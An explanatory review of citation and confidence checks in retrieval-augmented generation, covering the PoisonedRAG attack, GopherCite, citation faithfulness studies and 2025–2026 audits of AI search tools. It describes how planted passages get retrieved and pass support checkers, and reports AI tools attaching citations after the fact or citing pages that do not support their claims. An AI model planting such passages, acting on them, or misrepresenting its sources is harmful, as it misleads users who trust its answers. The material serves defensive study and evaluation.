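# Citation requirements and confidence thresholds as defences against unreliable retrieved evidence

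## How retrieval-based answers are made, and where the two checks sit

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers use it because a model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and because a model without documents to draw on sometimes invents facts. AI search engines, company help desks and medical research tools work this way. The answer depends on the documents, some of which are wrong. A poisoned passage is retrieved text that someone planted or altered to produce a false answer.

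Two safeguards are common. A citation gate lets a system state a claim only if it cites a source for it, and often also checks that the source supports the claim. A confidence gate lets a system give a definite answer only if a confidence score exceeds a set threshold. Cloud providers offer such checks mainly to filter out hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. How much these checks also help against false documents depends on where they sit in the system and what they measure.

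### One question through the system

In an example from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a user asks who the CEO of OpenAI is, and an attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook" instead of "Sam Altman."

Indexing comes first, long before anyone asks a question. Software collects the documents, cuts them into passages of a few hundred words and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The collection can be large; one that Zou and colleagues used, drawn from Wikipedia, holds 2,681,468 passages.

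When a question arrives, a component called the retriever computes an embedding for it too, and picks the few passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Most of the experiments described here use the top five. The similarity score measures only relevance, not who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

The next step is generation, in which the system puts the five passages and the question into one prompt and sends it to the language model. The standard prompt in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes the instruction "Answer the question given the information in those contexts," which presents the passages as information regardless of what they contain.

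Either the model writes citation markers as it composes the answer, or a separate program compares the finished answer with the retrieved passages and adds the markers. The reader then sees a sentence followed by a number or a link.

False material enters through the documents. Anyone can publish an open web page, and a system that searches the web may pick it up. A customer, supplier or employee can upload a file to a shared collection. Someone with editing rights can change a record that was correct when the system first indexed it. Zou and colleagues list malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news sites and company insiders as routes. They also cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

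Both gates usually act after the model has drafted an answer and before the reader sees it. By then, a poisoned passage has already been indexed and retrieved, and has shaped the draft. The citation gate compares the draft with the retrieved text, and the confidence gate compares a confidence score with a threshold. Neither checks provenance, the record of where a document came from, who admitted it and whether anyone has altered it. A document manifest, which lists the documents admitted to a collection, works earlier in the process.

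A confidence gate can also sit before retrieval. FLARE, one of the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, first has the model answer without documents and retrieves them only if the probability of that answer falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues found it strongly resistant to poisoning, because the system often skips the step at which planted text would reach the model. This gate gives no such protection on questions the model cannot answer confidently alone, which are the questions people built RAG to answer.

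### Five questions about a citation

Suppose the attack works and the system displays "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI", with a numbered source. A citation check could test whether the source exists, whether the system retrieved it, whether it supports the claim, whether it caused the answer, or whether what it says is true.

A program can easily check that a cited source exists by following the link or looking up the record, which catches invented references. It can just as easily check that the cited passage was retrieved by comparing it with the list of passages the system sent to the model. A poisoned passage passes both tests because it is a real document that the system fetched.

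A cited text supports a claim if the text, taken at its word, is enough to establish the claim. The claim can still be false if the text is wrong. The usual tool for checking support is a support checker, a model that classifies a passage as entailing a claim, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service of this kind. A developer submits an answer with reference texts, which Google calls "facts". The service returns a support score between 0 and 1 and adds citations sentence by sentence. The citation threshold defaults to 0.6, and raising it gives fewer but stronger citations.

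A sentence counts as grounded only if the reference texts entail all of it, so a partly correct sentence is ungrounded. In one of Google's examples, the reference texts describe the film *Titanic*, and the answer names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. That sentence gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film, and the answer's overall score drops to 0.54. The service takes the supplied "facts" as given, so if they name Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO, an answer repeating that error counts as grounded under Google's definition, while a correct answer does not.

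Amazon's version can block an answer if its score is too low. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, any information missing from the source counts as ungrounded. If a model disregarded a poisoned passage and correctly answered "Sam Altman" from memory, its answer could therefore be blocked. Text that a developer marks as the grounding source also skips the product's other filters by default, including the one for prompt attacks.

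A citation is faithful if it points to the source that actually led the model to its answer, which is harder to establish than whether the source supports the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separated the two properties and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Models often settle on an answer first and then attach a passage that fits. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reran this kind of experiment with an added control and found roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. One in seven is the safer figure for ordinary use, because 57% is a maximum and the later experiment was better controlled. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate of unfaithful citations.

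Common citation checks do not test whether the cited passage caused the answer. Testing that requires an experiment, such as removing the passage and running the question again. Even this test would not help much against a straightforward poisoning attack, because the planted passage did cause the answer and a citation to it is therefore faithful.

None of these checks tests whether an answer is true, which would take evidence from outside the retrieved passages. The Tim Cook answer can therefore pass all four kinds of check, for existence, retrieval, support and cause, and reach the reader with an approved citation. This creates false assurance, in which passing a check raises trust in an answer without making it more likely to be true.

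### Where a confidence score comes from

Developers use four main kinds of confidence score:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the words it produced, and calculating it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which many commercial models do not expose.
- The model's own rating is a figure, such as 90%, that the model writes next to its answer on request.
- Agreement between repeated samples is the share of runs that give the same answer when the system puts the question to the model several times; *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses four runs for most questions.
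- A separate scoring model estimates the chance of error from the text of the answer or from the first model's internal activity, two variants that *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares with the model's own ratings.

All four can go wrong in the same way when the evidence is false. The model reads the poisoned passage before it produces the words, the rating or the repeated samples, and five runs over the same five passages can all give the same false answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested the model's own rating by giving two small open models a correct passage, first alone and then with two passages that contradicted it. The stated confidence stayed about the same but became a less reliable guide to whether the answer was correct.

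### PoisonedRAG and the 2025 benchmark

Researchers usually measure new attacks and defences against PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, lists it as an authoritative work on poisoning. The attacker in this scenario is fairly weak, because he cannot read the collection or query the model and can only add a few texts for each question whose answer he wants to corrupt.

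Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for an attack to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the planted passage ranks among the top few for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when it reads that passage. Their comparisons show that an attack needs both. Texts that the retriever almost always selected, but that did not support the false answer, succeeded on 1% to 3% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google searches. Texts that were written to make the model give the false answer, but that the retriever never selected, succeeded on 2%.

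The generation condition explains much of the trouble with citation gates. A passage that leads a model to answer "Tim Cook" normally states that answer plainly, so it also supports the claim. An attacker who meets the condition therefore usually satisfies the support checker without extra work.

When an attacker planted five texts per question among the 2.7 million passages, a system running Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. Before the attack, the same system had answered only 70% correctly. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2, so the result is now historical.

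A smaller experiment suggests that a model's existing knowledge only partly protects it from unreliable passages. Yigit-Sert (*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, 2026) took 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without documents and supplied three false passages for each. The model then answered 57% of the questions incorrectly. It also answered 38% incorrectly when given passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, so the false content accounts for only about 19 percentage points of the error rate.

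In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks and 7 defences through the same tests. PoisonedRAG had a 62% success rate on Natural Questions in the standard set-up, well short of 97%. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the language models used. When GPT-4.1 both wrote the planted texts and answered the questions, the rate rose to 84%. Several other attacks exceeded 85% in the standard set-up.

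Adding five correct texts per question to the collection cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding thirty cut it to 3%. The most persistent attack in the benchmark still succeeded 50% of the time with five added texts and 20% with thirty. These conditions favoured the defender, because the researchers had a model write the added texts for the questions under attack and made them easy to retrieve. Few real collections hold thirty such passages on an obscure point.

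The defences did less well. The table gives their results on Natural Questions against the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever.

| Defence | What it does | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 62% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before retrieval | 62% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | Drops unnatural-sounding text | 60% | 27% |
| Norm filter | Drops texts with unusually large embeddings | 61% | 27% |
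| AstuteRAG | Merges passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 39% |
| InstructRAG | Makes the model explain how the passages lead to its answer | 57% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines | 31% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Filters passages, then weighs the rest against the model's knowledge | 5% | 68% |

None of the seven defences is a citation gate or a confidence gate in the sense used here. InstructRAG comes closest to a citation requirement because it requires the model to show how its answer follows from the passages. It lowered the attack's success by five points. TrustRAG lowered it much more, but also reduced the share of questions answered correctly, which was 82% with no defence and no attack. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG's filter often discarded all the retrieved passages, including harmless ones.

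### Measuring the result on ten answers

The percentages above are attack success rates, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. An example with ten invented questions shows what this rate leaves out. Each question has a poisoned passage in the collection, and a confidence gate withholds any answer scoring below 0.65.

| Question | Confidence | Model's draft | What the reader gets |
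|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | Attacker's answer | Attacker's answer |
| 2 | 0.94 | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | 0.90 | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | 0.88 | Attacker's answer | Attacker's answer |
| 5 | 0.84 | Correct | Correct |
| 6 | 0.78 | Attacker's answer | Attacker's answer |
| 7 | 0.70 | Correct | Correct |
| 8 | 0.60 | Attacker's answer | Refusal |
| 9 | 0.50 | Correct | Refusal |
| 10 | 0.40 | Another wrong answer | Refusal |

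Without the gate, the attack succeeds on four questions out of ten, or 40%. With it, the rate is 30%.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers rather than refuses. Here the gate reduces it from 100% to 70%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and it rises from 50% (five of ten) to 57% (four of seven).

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. The ten drafts have an average confidence of 0.75, but only half of them are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size:

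ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Confidence averages 0.904 and accuracy is 0.6 in the top five rows, compared with 0.596 and 0.4 in the bottom five. The gaps are 0.304 and 0.196, so the ECE, which is their average here, is 0.25.

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five correct and five wrong drafts make 25 pairs. The correct draft scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.56. An AUROC this low is realistic. Liu and colleagues found average AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.68, and average ECEs above 0.4, in four small open models with ordinary retrieval and no attack.

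On question 8, the gate replaced the attacker's answer with a refusal, which lowered attack success from 40% to 30%. Displaying a correct answer would have lowered it by the same amount, because attack success counts refusals and correct answers the same way. A system that refused every question would therefore have an attack success rate of zero. Coverage and selective accuracy do distinguish the two outcomes. If the system had displayed a correct answer to question 8, coverage would be 80% and selective accuracy five in eight.

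The gate can lower the attacker's success rate across all questions while raising the attacker's share of the answers readers see. Before the gate, four of the ten displayed answers (40%) were the attacker's. Afterwards, three of the seven displayed answers (43%) are, although the rate across all ten questions has fallen to 30%.

The same effect appears in real data. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations and counted refusals, correct answers and successful attacks separately. Attack success was about 17 percentage points lower with Llama 4 Scout than with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while correct answers were about 9 points higher and refusals 8 points higher. Nearly half of Llama's apparent advantage therefore came from refusing to answer.

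Six of the 13 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark try to make the system reply that it does not know, so a refusal counts as a success for the attacker. A stricter gate could help these attacks by making the system refuse more often.

Measured attack success also depends on how researchers recognise the attacker's answer. Many, including Zou and colleagues, count an attack as successful if the attacker's wording appears anywhere in the reply. Zou and colleagues found that this method gave similar results to human judgement on undefended systems. It works less well once a defence makes the model discuss its evidence, because a reply that mentions Tim Cook in order to reject him still counts as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same TrustRAG outputs both ways, on 100 questions with one poisoned passage each. With word matching, they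 counted 60 successful attacks both with and without the defence. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the count was 35 without the defence and 11 with it, though about ten replies in each condition were too unclear to classify.

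## GopherCite: verified quotes and the option to decline

GopherCite, which the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in March 2022, is an early system with both a citation gate and a confidence gate. It backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, and it replied "I don't know" when the answer's score fell below a threshold. Its underlying language model, Gopher, is far weaker than today's leading models. The experiment still matters because Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had people judge the same answers twice, once for whether the quotation supported them and once for whether they were true.

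The researchers were mainly trying to stop the model from inventing facts. Their announcement, *GopherCite* (2022), gives the example of a question about how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher on its own listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, although the town did not host the 1936 Games. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives the dates as 1932 and 1980.

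### How the system produced a verbatim quote

The system sent each question unchanged to Google Search and collected up to ten pages. It then wrote up to 64 drafts per question, working through the pages in turn so that each draft drew on a single page. Each draft contained a claim, the page's title and a quotation from the page, in that order, with special markers between the parts so that software could separate them.

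The markers also allowed the software to control the quotation through a method called constrained sampling. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. GopherCite could pick any token while writing the claim. In the title, the software blocked every token that did not fit the title of a retrieved page, and in the quotation, it blocked every token that did not come from a continuous stretch of the retrieved text. Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

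Constrained sampling is meant to guarantee that a cited source exists and that the system retrieved it, but it does not ensure that the model quotes the right passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) applied a similar constraint to two small open models and found that they chose the right document more reliably than the right passage within it. On questions from experts in 32 fields, one model scored 66 out of 100 for choosing documents and 27 for choosing passages.

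The constraint also does not make a citation faithful. GopherCite wrote its claim first and picked the quotation afterwards, and Menick and colleagues say they did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the claim.

### What the raters judged

Paid raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning that it would make a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. They also judged whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true."

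An answer could meet one standard, plausibility or support, without meeting the other. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the river Aire that is home to a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford", with a quotation that mentions the team but neither the county nor the river. Raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit to do so. The quoted page did state this, and raters marked the answer supported but not plausible.

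The instructions told raters not to look anything up, and the screen showed them the page's title but not its web address. The instructions for the main rating task also told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. Raters were supposed to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, so the ratings tested truth only as far as the rater's own knowledge went.

The researchers then trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict which answer the raters would prefer and whether they would find each answer both supported and plausible. They trained it on 33,242 comparisons between pairs of answers, of which 5,817 came from a converted fact-checking dataset. Like the raters, it received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

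The reward model's score guided further training of GopherCite, selected the best draft for each question, and served as the confidence score. If the best draft scored below a fixed threshold, the reader saw "I don't know." Menick and colleagues also tried using the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer as the confidence score, but the reward model was better at separating good answers from bad ones.

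The citation requirement and the confidence threshold were not independent. The confidence score predicted whether raters would approve the answer and its citation, and the raters had no means of checking the source. A convincing quotation could therefore help a false answer both meet the citation requirement and get a high confidence score.

### What refusals cost

Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. The figure was 67% on 121 questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both figures have a margin of error of six or seven points. The answers supplied with Natural Questions, shown with the Wikipedia passages that human annotators had selected as evidence, scored only slightly higher, at 83.5%.

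Much of this performance came from choosing the best of 64 drafts. When the system showed its first draft instead, the Natural Questions figure was 50%. The ELI5 questions were also easier than usual, because the researchers kept only those whose top Reddit answer linked to a source.

Approval rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5 when the threshold was set so that the system attempted about 70% of questions. The table converts these rates into answers per 100 questions.

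| | Approved answers | Rejected answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions, all attempted | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, 70% attempted | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, all attempted | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, 70% attempted | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, the 30 refusals removed more good answers (17) than bad ones (13). Refusing 30 questions at random would have removed about 24 good answers and 6 bad ones, so the score did help identify bad answers. On ELI5, the refusals removed more bad answers (19) than good ones (11), partly because there were more bad answers to remove.

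"Good" here means that raters approved the answer. The announcement describes the 80% as questions that GopherCite answered "correctly", but the raters could not establish that. In a July 2022 interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Daniel Filan asked Irving, a co-author of the paper, how many of the approved answers were correct. Irving replied that he did not think the team had computed a good estimate. He thought that supported but false answers were quite infrequent on these questions.

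### Supported but false

The team measured the difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. In one task, raters saw each claim with its quotation and judged it as before. In another, they saw the claim without its quotation, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, and judged whether it was truthful and whether it was informative. The baseline was Gopher answering without citations.

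| | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gopher, no citations | not applicable | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

On TruthfulQA, raters approved 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible, but only 22.4% were truthful. Even if raters approved every truthful answer, 36.9% of all answers were approved without being truthful, which is more than 60% of the approved answers. The rate would be lower on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA's questions are designed to provoke errors.

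Gopher's higher truthfulness score is misleading, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful reply. Almost 10 of Gopher's 31 points came from replies that were truthful but uninformative. Adding quotations made little difference to how often a reader got an answer that was both truthful and informative, with the two systems at 21.2% and 22.2%. However, GopherCite almost always gave an informative answer, and 78% of its answers were not truthful, against 69% for Gopher.

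GopherCite attempted every question in this test, and the researchers reported no TruthfulQA results with the threshold. A threshold would have raised the truthfulness score to some extent, since refusals count as truthful. But of every 100 answers, 78 were untruthful, and raters approved at least 37 of those. A reward model that predicted the raters' approval perfectly would have given those 37 or more answers high scores, so the threshold would not have blocked them.

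Two examples show how raters came to approve false answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page titled "Red Bull", which gives the company's slogan as "it gives you wings." When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do this.

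Both pages were accurate, but the answers treated a slogan and a plot summary as facts about the world. A strict support checker should reject both answers, because a page that reports a slogan does not establish that the slogan is literally true. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims were false, and Menick and colleagues think that more attention to such cases could narrow the gap. Better rating would not help with a page that states a falsehood outright, like the planted page about Tim Cook.

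The requirement to quote also makes some true answers hard to support. The correct reply to the Red Bull question is that the drink does not make you grow wings, but this is rarely written down, so the system has nothing to quote. GopherCite did correctly answer "all of it" when asked what percentage of the brain people use, because it found an article debunking the myth that people use only 10%. Menick and colleagues give another difficult example, the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations, but GopherCite could give only one quotation per answer.

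### Trust in the sources

Menick and colleagues say they took no specific steps to protect GopherCite against unreliable sources and passed retrieved documents to the model "no matter where they come from." They considered a list of approved sites but thought it unworkable, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every topic. They suggested debate as a possible remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the claim.

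GopherCite would have been vulnerable to pages that people plant for AI search tools to find, because its reward model scored each draft alongside its own quotation and did not count how many pages agreed. Suppose nine retrieved pages named Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO and one planted page named Tim Cook. About a tenth of the drafts would come from the planted page, and a single "Tim Cook" draft with a clear quotation could win. The researchers did not report testing this, but the weakness follows from how the system chose its answers.

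### Later training methods

GopherCite's training depended on thousands of human ratings. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replaced them with a test that the model runs on itself. For each statement in an answer, the software computes how probable the model finds that statement when it sees only the cited sentences, and again when it sees everything except those sentences. The reward for the citation is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

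reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything else)

If the probability is 0.5 with only the cited sentences and 0.005 without them, the reward is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. If it is 0.5 in both cases, the reward is zero because the citation made no difference.

Chuang and colleagues applied this method to a model with 8 billion parameters that could already cite sources. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, its citation score rose from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. The score measures how fully the cited sentences support the statements and how many of the citations are relevant. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8.

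SelfCite addresses the faithfulness problem that GopherCite left open by rewarding citations to the text the model actually relied on. It does not protect against a poisoned passage, because citing the passage that produced the false answer earns a high reward.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used rewards to teach a search agent, a model that can run several searches before it answers, when to refuse. The agent had to cite documents for its answer or reply "not enough information." A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The reward for refusing was higher on questions where an earlier version of the model had usually failed.

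That reward is hard to set. When the researchers used the same refusal reward for every question, a value of just 0.05 led a model without prior search training to refuse 99.9% of the time. The adjustable reward worked much better on a model that had first learned to search from examples. Refusals rose from 1% to 19% of questions, and the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while wrong answers fell by about 16 percentage points.

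This training target is closer to truth than GopherCite's, because the reward depends on matching a known correct answer rather than on whether raters find a quotation convincing. But the agent was trained and tested on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with no planted pages, so it had little chance to learn that a page can answer a question clearly and still be wrong. The researchers warn that misinformation in the documents an agent searches can shape what it treats as true.

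## Audits of AI search and research tools: do the cited pages support the answer?

GopherCite backed each answer with one quotation from one page. Research agents now search the web many times for a single question and write long reports in their own words, with links throughout. A reader can check such a report only by opening the links. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they do this.

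In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) automated this checking for 14 models. They had the models answer 130 research questions from two public benchmarks, using a research agent with web search. Their prompt set the citation format and a minimum amount of searching, so the results apply to the models in that set-up and not to commercial products.

Each citation received three yes-or-no scores, for whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. The table gives selected results, with a simple average over the 11 commercial models in the last row.

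| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 84% | 69% | 24% |
| Average, 11 commercial models | 98% | 89% | 55% |

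These links almost always lead to a working page on the right subject, but nearly half the time the page omits or contradicts the claim it is cited for. The three open models produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

Onweller and colleagues call the last score "Fact Check" and describe it as factual accuracy. But the judge compares the claim only with the cited page, so the score measures whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

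Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59% to its predecessor's 52%.

The amount of searching may explain part of this. In a separate experiment, the researchers capped the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two models could make. As the cap rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suspect information overload, in which a model given many pages mixes up which fact came from which. More searching may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

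### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To score a report, software finds the citations, splits the text into sentences, treats each sentence as a claim and pairs it with its citation. Writers often put one link at the end of several sentences, so Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The software downloads every cited page, and a language model checks each claim against its page. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain. The researchers calibrated the model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

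Two kinds of error in the method lower the score. The pairing rule can assign a citation to a sentence it was never meant to cover. The judge also checks one page at a time, so if a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages, both pairs fail even though the pages together support the sentence. The judge could also raise the score by passing claims that may be consistent with the page but not supported by it.

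Researchers often summarise such verdicts with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that have adequate support from their citations. Take an invented answer about a bridge, with four claims and three cited pages:

| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A | Yes | No, page A has the wrong year |
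| It is 420 metres long. | B | No | Yes |
| It closed for repairs in 2019. | A and C | Yes, both do | Yes |
| It reopened in 2021. | None | | Yes |

The answer contains four citations, because page A appears twice. Three support their claims, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. The "Fact Check" score of Onweller and colleagues is closer to precision, because a claim with no citation forms no pair and cannot lower the score. A model could therefore raise its precision by citing only its safest claims, but this would lower its recall.

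Neither measure uses the last column. Three of the four claims are true. A strict citation gate would delete two true claims, about the bridge's length and its reopening, and keep one true claim and one false one, so the share of true claims would fall from 75% to 50%. This happens only because page A is wrong. If every cited page were accurate, every claim that passed a perfect gate would be true.

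### Two audits from 2025

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test in February 2025 and published it in Columbia Journalism Review that March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in all. To keep the task easy, they chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

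Researchers checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and link. Overall, more than 60% of the answers were incorrect, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers cited broken or invented links.

Most tools rarely declined to answer, though Copilot declined more often than it answered. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they gave definite answers more often. Declining was sometimes the right response, since some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. The researchers ran each query only once, and they tested only whether a tool could identify a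 source, not whether a source supported a longer answer.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested whether AI assistants' sources supported their claims. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on this and other criteria.

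Of all the answers, 31% had a significant sourcing problem, such as giving no direct source, and another 25% had lesser sourcing problems. Gemini's rate of significant problems was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate was 18%.

When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, for example, ChatGPT gave many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". The assistants refused to answer even less often than in the Tow Center test, declining 17 of 3,113 questions, counting extra questions from individual broadcasters.

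### Better models or different tasks?

These percentages measure different things. Onweller and colleagues scored single claims, while the EBU's journalists rated whole answers, which have more chances to fail. If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

The tasks also differ in difficulty. The Tow Center asked for a specific article, and a tool that could not find it was prone to inventing a link. A research agent chooses its own sources and can copy links from its search results. The change of task therefore explains some of the improvement from the broken links of early 2025 to the 98% of links that worked in 2026.

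The best evidence that the tools themselves improved is the BBC's comparison of its own results from December 2024 with those from May and June 2025. According to the EBU report, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot and also fell for ChatGPT and Perplexity, but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 of 362 to 1 of 237. The later questions may have been easier because they included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. On the other hand, the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and only free versions in the second.

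Neither audit appears to have had a newer round. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gives the 2025 figures.

A more recent test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used queries built around false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test shows that a chatbot can often reject a well-known falsehood, but it does not measure whether the links support the answer.

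On balance, missing and broken links have become less common. There is weaker evidence that cited pages now support claims more often. It comes mainly from the BBC's six-month comparison, and the newer models in the 2026 test did not consistently outperform the older ones.

### A curated collection against the open web

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* that invented and misattributed references are becoming less of a problem. They focus on a problem that better models do not solve: even a system with flawless citations depends on the quality of the pages it cites. They cite Onweller and colleagues, among others, as evidence that citation has improved. That paper is weak evidence of improvement, because it has no earlier round to compare with and found that 45% of cited claims lacked support. Einarsson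 and colleagues' point about source quality holds whether or not miscitation is becoming less common.

They tested it on Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks, and the service was preparing to reopen. The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once using only about 670 vetted articles from the service's archive and once searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers, some more than once, and flagged sources they considered unfit.

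| | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviews in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those, factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Of those, drawing on relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

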